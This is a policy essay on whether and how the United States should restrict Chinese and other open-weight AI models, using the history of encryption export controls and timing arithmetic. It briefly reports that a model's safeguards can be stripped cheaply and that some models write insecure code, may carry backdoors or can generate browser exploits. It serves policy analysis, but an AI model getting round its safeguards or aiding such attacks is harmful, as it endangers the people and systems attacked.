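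The chairmen compared the situation to the Huawei removal programme, which took years and billions of dollars, but their own evidence suggests a shorter job. In the foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner say that replacing products derived from Chinese models "can take months of work". Finding those products may be harder than replacing them, because anyone can rename a downloaded model and build it into something else, whereas a radio stays where the carrier installed it. Payment records would not reveal that Airbnb and DoorDash used these models, because neither company had paid a Chinese developer.

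Broader figures on adoption are much weaker than the company evidence. Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Lutnick on 29 July that nearly 80% of American start-ups build applications on Chinese models (Cotton 2026). He cited a March report from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The number probably comes from Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, who told *The Economist* in 2025 that a start-up pitching to his firm with an open model had about an 80% chance of using a Chinese one. Casado later put the share of start-ups using open models at 20% to 30%. Together, his estimates imply that 16% to 24% of start-ups used a Chinese model, but they are one investor's impression of the companies that sought funding from him.

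Another popular figure, that Chinese models handle 61% of traffic, appears to come from OpenRouter, a service that passes each customer's request to the model the customer chooses. In February 2026, Chinese models accounted for about that share of the text going through the service's ten busiest models. The calculation excluded OpenRouter's other models and all requests sent directly to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. OpenRouter also has customers worldwide, so the figure does not measure American use. It would also exclude companies like Airbnb that run their models without OpenRouter, so it could understate some kinds of use even if it overstates the total.

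The committees' headline figure is that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading open-model repository. This figure has a clearer denominator than the others, but a student who tries a model once and a company that builds a product on it can each count as one download. None of these percentages measures dependence, because none reflects how hard it would be to switch to other models.

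### Rules for agencies, contractors and hosts

The restrictions still under discussion mostly concern people who work for the government. The Pentagon already bars its staff and contractors from using DeepSeek, and some other agencies have blocked it internally. Cotton wants to extend these bans to more Chinese models and bar contractors across the government from using them. He was especially worried about defence contractors using Cursor to write military software.

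Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the House chairmen made 12 recommendations. The recommendations would keep Chinese models out of federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver process, and out of sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Their wording on contractors is narrower than Cotton's. Under it, a company could use Qwen for its ordinary customers and a different model for a federal contract, whereas a ban on "contractor use" might cover the whole company.

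Bans of this kind are politically easier because they apply to firms that have chosen to take federal money, which gives the government the same leverage the FCC had over rural carriers. Enforcement is less certain, because a contractor cannot promise to avoid Moonshot's models if its suppliers don't reveal which models they build on, as Anysphere's customers discovered. The chairmen also want a standard for tracing a model's origin and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

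A broader rule could target cloud companies. The Commerce Department already has the power to block foreign technology that threatens American communications and supply chains. It used this power in 2024 to ban antivirus software from the Russian firm Kaspersky, and in January 2025 to ban a category of Chinese technology in internet-connected cars. A similar rule could stop American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to servers in China. It would most affect large models such as Kimi K3, because few customers own enough hardware to run them without a host.

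These measures would do much more to protect American businesses that stopped using Chinese models than to stop attackers from using them. A Chinese model might write insecure code or have a hidden backdoor. The security company CrowdStrike, which signed the July letter, found that DeepSeek's R1 model was up to 50% more likely to produce code with severe flaws when the prompt touched on topics Beijing considers sensitive. But attackers will ignore rules about procurement or hosting, and barring Airbnb from using Qwen would not stop them from removing a model's safeguards or using it to break into banks. The House chairmen report that someone could strip most of the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open model for about $4,400, cutting its refusals from roughly 95% of dangerous requests to between 3% and 6%. They also cite a wave of break-ins at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly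 used a DeepSeek model.

### Ban, test, subsidise or leave alone

The best argument for a quick ban is that dependence on Chinese models will grow. If DoorDash can replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, a ban in 2026 would do it fairly little harm, but the harm from a ban will increase as more models are built into larger systems. The House chairmen's evidence also suggests that Beijing wants this dependence to grow. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described the approach as combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

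Uren opposes an outright ban because Chinese models do work that American companies cannot easily get done otherwise. They are cheap, customers can run them on their own hardware, and Hugging Face's experience showed they can help the victims of an attack. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official who thinks the threat is serious, also warns against rushing. A ban could not recall weights people had already downloaded, and without published evidence it would look arbitrary to allies and businesses. The essay proposes regular government testing, which it says $60 million a year would cover, then standards, and finally restrictions on particular developers or uses.

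Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes going further in ignoring where a model comes from. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, would have to pass tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control before anyone could offer it on the American market. China could hardly call the principle unfair, since it imposes its own approval process on AI models, including American ones. Moonshot could win access with a safe model even if an American competitor's model was kept off the market as dangerous.

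Open weights make equal treatment difficult. If later tests expose a flaw in a hosted model, its provider can repair or withdraw it. Officials could order hosts to stop offering an open model, but private copies would remain in use. Removing a model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars, so someone would also have to decide whether each modified version needs its own test.

Anthropic's position overlaps with this one. It opposes a "blanket ban on open-weights models" and wants safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, but it also wants measures against distillation by companies in authoritarian states that are trying to overtake the United States. Critics see the demand for measures against distillation as a way to get rid of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. Such measures would benefit Anthropic commercially, but that doesn't make the security concern false. *Sens. Schiff and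 Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026) describes a narrower response, which would let AI companies share information about distillation attacks.

Almost everyone in the dispute wants better American open models. Cotton and the House chairmen both call for a national effort to build them, and the July signatories asked for shared data, testing tools, and computing power for start-ups and researchers. A good American substitute would make a later restriction on Chinese models much less disruptive, as new refrigerants did for the ban on CFCs. It might also make the restriction less necessary, because companies would have fewer reasons to pick a Chinese model. But training a competitive model takes time and money, and Chinese developers can keep improving theirs in the meantime.

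Opponents of restricting open release also include people with an obvious interest. When the House committees extended their inquiry to DoorDash at the end of July, Chinese experts called it politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers, according to *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. They are right about costs, however, and the House chairmen themselves name low prices as a main reason for adoption.

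### Limits from Beijing

Chinese companies or their government may end the supply before Washington does. In July there were reports that Beijing was considering export controls on new open-weight models, and in November the House chairmen wrote that it had reportedly considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced ones. Uren expects the Chinese government to lose patience with companies that publish increasingly powerful hacking tools for anyone in China or abroad to use. A Z.ai manager told an interviewer in late 2025 that the company had to be open "right now" for people to use its models, so it could change its policy once they do.

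Under an export control, American companies could keep using the copies they already have, but they would lose access to new versions. Airbnb's version of Qwen, for example, would still answer guests. Over a year or two, the companies' models would fall behind those of competitors who paid for closed ones. Kimi K3's licence creates a milder form of the same pressure, since the largest sellers of AI services already have to negotiate with Moonshot. Companies therefore come to depend on a supplier of open weights mostly because they expect updates.

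### Permission before release

In the autumn, Congress turned to rules that would also apply to American developers. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. By early December there were three more detailed proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

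| Proposal | Sponsors | Condition for releasing an advanced model | Who tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Two House Democrats and a Republican | It meets federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary does not block it | Government staff working inside the company |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | The government approves it | Independent organisations |
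| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | It goes through an evaluation, but there are no binding federal standards | Independent organisations |

The MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system like the one Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2023. The SAFE AI Act, which its sponsors outlined on 19 November, comes closest to requiring permission to train. It would let federal officials limit how fast a company's models improve or how much the company puts into developing them, and the tests would apply even before a company used a model internally. Its sponsors would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. As with SB 1047, developers of open weights would find that liability the hardest to manage.

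A definition in the July version of the FRONTIER Act shows how far the argument about open models had moved. Under Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), information from a model would not count towards a catastrophic risk if the public could already get it in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A company could therefore defend its model by pointing to a textbook, but not to Kimi K3. By contrast, under the Diffusion rule of January 2025, each better open release would have loosened the controls on closed models. Trahan has since revised the bill.

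None of these powers would apply to Moonshot's decision to publish in China. If the law bound only developers in the United States, Meta would need approval to release weights but Moonshot would not, which might push more American companies towards Chinese models. To avoid that, Congress would also have to cover companies that host or resell foreign weights. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. That gap is shorter than the 18 months that would pass between the SAFE AI Act becoming law and most of it taking effect.

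The bills also have little time left in this Congress, which ends in early January, and only the SAFE draft has a Republican sponsor. If they don't pass by then, their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, the trade group that fought the encryption export controls in the 1990s, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models. It argued that companies across many industries already benefit from them, partly through lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

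## How far the cryptography record applies to AI model weights

Some defenders of open-weight models think the dispute over restricting them repeats an earlier one over encryption. Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China*, an essay from a cryptocurrency advocacy group, calls it "the lesson of the first Crypto War all over again". Criminals and hostile states were never going to use the Clipper chip, so only law-abiding people would have had weaker protection. On this view, limits on open models would likewise hold back defenders while attackers used whatever they liked. That conclusion depends on how closely weights resemble encryption.

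### Copies and foreign suppliers

Encryption software and model weights are both easy to copy. Kimi K3 is far bigger than PGP, but a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer its 5.6 terabytes of weights in about 12 hours. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, contrasts weights with quantum computers, which need bulky refrigerators that officials can trace. He is right about copying, but running Kimi K3 takes a room of expensive chips, whereas PGP ran on a home computer.

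Foreign supply is better for open-weight models than it was for encryption. In the 1990s, officials could fairly say that hardly any foreign firm had built encryption into popular software. Now the best open models are foreign. On the index used in Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323. But the supply is more concentrated. Dozens of countries made encryption products in the 1990s, whereas the strongest open models come from a few companies in one country, whose government could tell them to stop publishing.

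### Whether weights are speech

In the Bernstein and Junger cases, courts gave encryption source code some First Amendment protection. The withdrawn Bernstein opinion has no legal force, but other courts still cite it, according to an article in Lawfare. No court seems to have decided whether the same protection covers model weights.

The argument for protecting model weights as speech starts from the fact that a rule would forbid publishing them. American courts are more suspicious of a licence to publish than of almost any other limit on speech. On this view, it matters little that few people can read weights. The judges in Junger's appeal pointed out that most people cannot read a musical score either, yet musicians communicate with scores. Researchers do study published weights to learn how models work, which they could not do with a model that only answers questions over the internet.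 In its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) to NTIA, the Abundance Institute, a think tank, argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power over both publishing and using open models. The civil-liberties group CDT (2024) was more cautious, telling NTIA that officials might have to tailor their rules to satisfy the amendment.

Opponents answer that source code won protection because programmers write it and read it to exchange ideas. An automatic process sets a model's billions of weights, and nearly everyone who downloads them wants to run the model. In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) argue that weights should not get First Amendment protection.

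Even if courts treated model weights as speech, that might not help a developer much. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order was aimed at what the program did. *The Once and Future Fable 5*, an online essay sympathetic to broad speech rights, also concedes that governments already regulate many things that count as speech.

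The case against First Amendment protection for weights looks stronger for a rule about what a model can do, such as a ban on releasing models that can carry out serious cyberattacks, than for one like Lutnick's June letter, which had no published standard or deadline. The Bernstein panel objected to much the same faults in the encryption rules. Hosted models could raise the separate question of whether a model's answers are protected speech. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues for protecting them.

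An existing statute may be a bigger obstacle to restricting model weights than the Constitution. The emergency-powers law behind most American sanctions exempts "informational materials", and Stout expects that exemption to impede a ban on a free model file, as it did restrictions on TikTok in 2020. Congress later passed a law aimed at TikTok, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. About 170 million Americans used the app by then, and the president repeatedly delayed enforcement. Speech law therefore seems more likely to block some restrictions than all of them.

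### Chips, hosts and standards

Phil Zimmermann could write an encryption program at home. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of scarce chips and a lot of money, so a government can find out who is able to do it. Coin Center replies that the internet also needed enormous investment and its protocols stayed open. That is a fair answer to the claim that nobody will pay for open models, but it does not address enforcement, because a company with a building full of chips is much easier to find than a programmer.

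In a recent example involving encryption itself, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December 2026 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms, saw no immediate threat to the public, and restricted access to the findings. The next day, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration had asked the laboratories to pause this work. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the NSA has also proposed security clearances for such research and a "first look" at the results. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports the agency's denial. If these reports are right, the NSA has sought more from a few companies than Admiral Inman could get from academic mathematicians around 1980.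 It can ask quietly because so few organisations can do the work.

Companies can also get around controls on the chips themselves. The White House's Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia servers through Thailand. Stout also cites a study in which Ernest Liu and three colleagues found that a 2007 American rule on exports to China cut the targeted imports in the short term but pushed the affected Chinese firms to do more research and file more patents. Stout calls chip restrictions "expensive speed bumps". The officials who ran the encryption controls might have accepted that description, since they were trying to cause delay.

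Most businesses that want a very large open model rent the machines to run it, which gives the government a second chokepoint. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication if officials pick the right chokepoints. Encryption software had no such second chokepoint, because it ran on the user's own computer.

The advantage fades as small models catch up with larger ones. Epoch AI, a research group, found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models' performance within a year or less, after which users can get that performance without a host.

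A cipher is also harder to leave than a model. A bank that changes its cipher needs every bank it exchanges payments with to support the new one, but a company can change models without asking anyone. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the programmer Willison (2026) tried the model using a command that works with any service that copies OpenAI's interface, and only had to give it a new address, key and model name. A business would still have to test its product again, and DoorDash thought its hardest replacement could take six months. In Arthur's terms, each new adopter adds less value to an AI model than to a cipher, so dependence on any single model should build more slowly.

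That reasoning works for a ban on one model or on Chinese models, but not for a ban on all powerful open weights. Under a ban that broad, a hospital that cannot send its records to an outside company would have nothing to switch to. Its position would be much closer to that of a bank in the 1990s told to use weak encryption.

### What the restriction takes away

Key escrow made the product worse for everyone who bought it, but withholding an unreleased model takes away nothing people already have, although they lose whatever good it would have done them. Encryption mostly just helps attackers hide, whereas a capable model can help them break into other people's computers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the Chinese open model GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000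 per attack.

Defenders want the same abilities. Stout thinks local models may be the only affordable way to detect phishing and review security logs on billions of devices. The best example of defensive use is Hugging Face turning to a Chinese model after the July break-in.

Whether withholding a model does any good depends on what attackers already have. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that if attackers can download an equally good model, withholding one weakens only the defenders. If they cannot, defenders with early access get time to make repairs. Key escrow offered no such benefit, and it left honest users with a permanent extra risk however few criminals had good encryption.

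### How far open models trail

Raschka measures the gap by counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, or about three months, because no better open model had appeared. Llama 3.1 405B had been 71 days behind at its release, DeepSeek's R1 130 and Kimi K3 95, so the lag has not fallen steadily. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

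Most estimates of the gap in cybersecurity are longer. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AISI, estimates four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. But CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found a shorter gap in hacking than in overall ability for GLM-5.2, released in June. The model matched a closed one from February in hacking, four months earlier, and one from the previous December in overall ability. The choice of tests evidently matters a good deal. All these gaps are measured from a closed model's public release, and laboratories may have had the ability privately for some time before that.

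### Why the window can reopen

Nobody can withdraw a model's weights after publication, but the model does go out of date. A good cipher from the 1990s was still secure 20 years later, so people who had one did not need a newer one. An attacker with a 2024 model, by contrast, is far worse equipped than one with a 2026 model. Developers, and any government with authority over them, can therefore decide afresh whether to publish each more capable model.

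Some Chinese companies already wait before publishing a model's weights. In August Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it published the weights. A government with authority over either company could have intervened during those intervals.

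The opportunity to restrict open weights may shrink with each new model. If the last open model could already be used to rob a bank, stopping the next one achieves less. Businesses also get used to having open weights in general, even if they change models every few months.

### Rules and releases, in months

Suppose a closed model goes on sale with an alarming ability, and officials want to stop developers within their reach from publishing weights with the same ability. Counting from the closed model's release, they succeed if

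months for the restriction to take effect < months until an open model catches up

Past cases suggest four speeds:

- **Order under existing powers.** Anthropic shut off Fable 5 three days after its release, or 0.1 months.
- **Quick agency rule.** The Clinton administration announced its last big relaxation of the encryption controls in September 1999 and put it into force four months later.
- **Agency rule after public comment.** The FCC proposed its subsidy rule on Huawei equipment in April 2018 and adopted it 19 months later.
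- **Statute.** The 1994 wiretap law passed eleven weeks after its introduction, which was fast. Adding the 18 months that the SAFE AI Act would allow before most of it applied gives 20.5 months.

| Action | Overall gap: 3 months | Cyber gap: 6.5 months | Fits a consumer machine: 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order under existing powers | 2.9 months early | 6.4 months early | 11.9 months early |
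| Quick agency rule | 1 month late | 2.5 months early | 8 months early |
| Rule after public comment | 16 months late | 12.5 months late | 7 months late |
| Statute | 17.5 months late | 14 months late | 8.5 months late |

The last column matters for rules on hosting companies because those rules become much less effective once people can run an equally good model at home.

The quick rule is the only action whose result depends on the gap. If open models trail by two months, about Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at release, the rule comes two months late. If they trail by ten months, the top of the British range for 2025, it comes six months early. The president's voluntary review of new models can also let officials start up to 30 days sooner. With an extra month, the quick rule would be on time for a three-month gap, but the statute would still be too late.

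A statute could still come in time for later models. If Congress took up a bill in January 2027 and moved at the speed assumed here, most of the law would apply from September 2028. If open versions follow closed models by three months, the law could stop open versions of closed models released after about June 2028. With the longer gap for cyber capabilities, it could stop open versions of those released after about March 2028. Once the law applied, officials could decide each case in days, as they did in June 2026, but under rules Congress had written.

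These estimates allow no time for users to switch, because nobody depends on a model that does not exist yet. If a ban covered a model already in use and gave businesses six months to replace it, an order would take full effect after 6.1 months, a quick rule after 10 and the statute after 26.5.

That notice would also give an American substitute time to improve. Ergo was 84 days behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's measure. If that gap held, an American open model would match the banned one before the six months were half over. Customers would then have roughly the same capability as before, though foreign competitors could be using something newer. If replacement took an afternoon, as it might for most of DoorDash's uses, officials would hardly need to give notice. If it took three years, a ban on that one model with equally long notice would be pointless, because the model would be obsolete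 before the ban applied.

The arithmetic covers only publishers that an American rule can reach, which leaves out Moonshot.

### Restrict early

The best precedent for early restriction is DES, whose key the NSA managed to shorten when hardly anyone had bought encryption equipment. An early rule also guards against the publication of a dangerous model, which cannot be undone, whereas the harm from a needless three-month wait is limited to the delay.

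But a government that acts before the harm is known may restrict the wrong thing. OpenAI held back GPT-2 for most of a year and then reported no strong evidence of misuse. Stout gives the example of quantum computing, which the Commerce Department put under export controls in September 2024, when nobody could say what its main commercial uses would be or which kind of machine would succeed. Such a mistake can last. Some websites still accepted export-grade keys in 2015. People who would have benefited from a product that a restriction prevented may never find out, so few of them will ask for a repeal.

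Officials have some help with this for AI that they did not have for encryption. New abilities usually appear in closed models first, so officials can observe an ability in a hosted model for a few months before it appears in open weights, and can act on a demonstration instead of a forecast. They could still guess wrong, because a demonstration is not the same as harm in the world. A mistaken restriction would do less damage if it expired after about a year unless officials published evidence for keeping it.

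### Leave open models alone

Stout would leave the weights unrestricted and put the duty on companies that sell access to models, because they can see accounts, payments and query patterns. He points out that Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts run by three Chinese laboratories.

Better policing of accounts might slow distillation, but it wouldn't stop someone from stripping the safeguards from an open model and running it on their own machine. A restriction can still be useful even if some people get around it. The encryption controls seem to have slowed the spread of products with strong encryption, even though people got around them for years.

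The argument for doing nothing is therefore convincing for weights that are already public, but much less so for an American company's next model, which the government can restrict before any copies exist. But if a Chinese company publishes an equally capable model three months later, the restriction will have delayed access by only three months and may have lost American companies some customers. The delay is useful only if defenders use that time to fix weaknesses.

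### Prepare first

Cryptography is a recent example of preparation. In August 2024 NIST published its first post-quantum standards, encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers that nobody had yet built. When AI models found weaknesses in older methods two years later, the replacement was ready, and officials could simply tell everyone to switch faster. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch in several years but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. That gives them up to seven months, close to the time assumed above for replacing AI models.

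For AI, preparation would mean passing a law that specifies which tested abilities justify holding back a model, sets a deadline for officials to decide, and lets a court review the decision. It would also mean having an alternative ready for users, as governments did when they banned CFCs. This policy fits the timing example best because passing the law in advance makes a quick and lawful order possible later.

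The strongest objection is that officials will misuse the power. They published no evidence for the June order on Anthropic, and VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". A statute might restrain this practice or make it permanent. The power could also drive away foreign customers even if no one uses it. Coin Center cites a diplomatic cable, published by Reuters, in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly told American diplomats to play down fears of an AI kill switch.

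Nearly everyone in Washington wants to replace the Chinese model Kimi with an American open-weight model. That would reduce reliance on China and the fear of hidden backdoors, but an attacker could remove the American model's safeguards just as cheaply. Funding such models would therefore make it easier to restrict Chinese weights later, but no easier to restrict open weights in general. To make that easier, users such as hospitals with confidential records would need a closed model they could run privately, at a price that competes with a free download.
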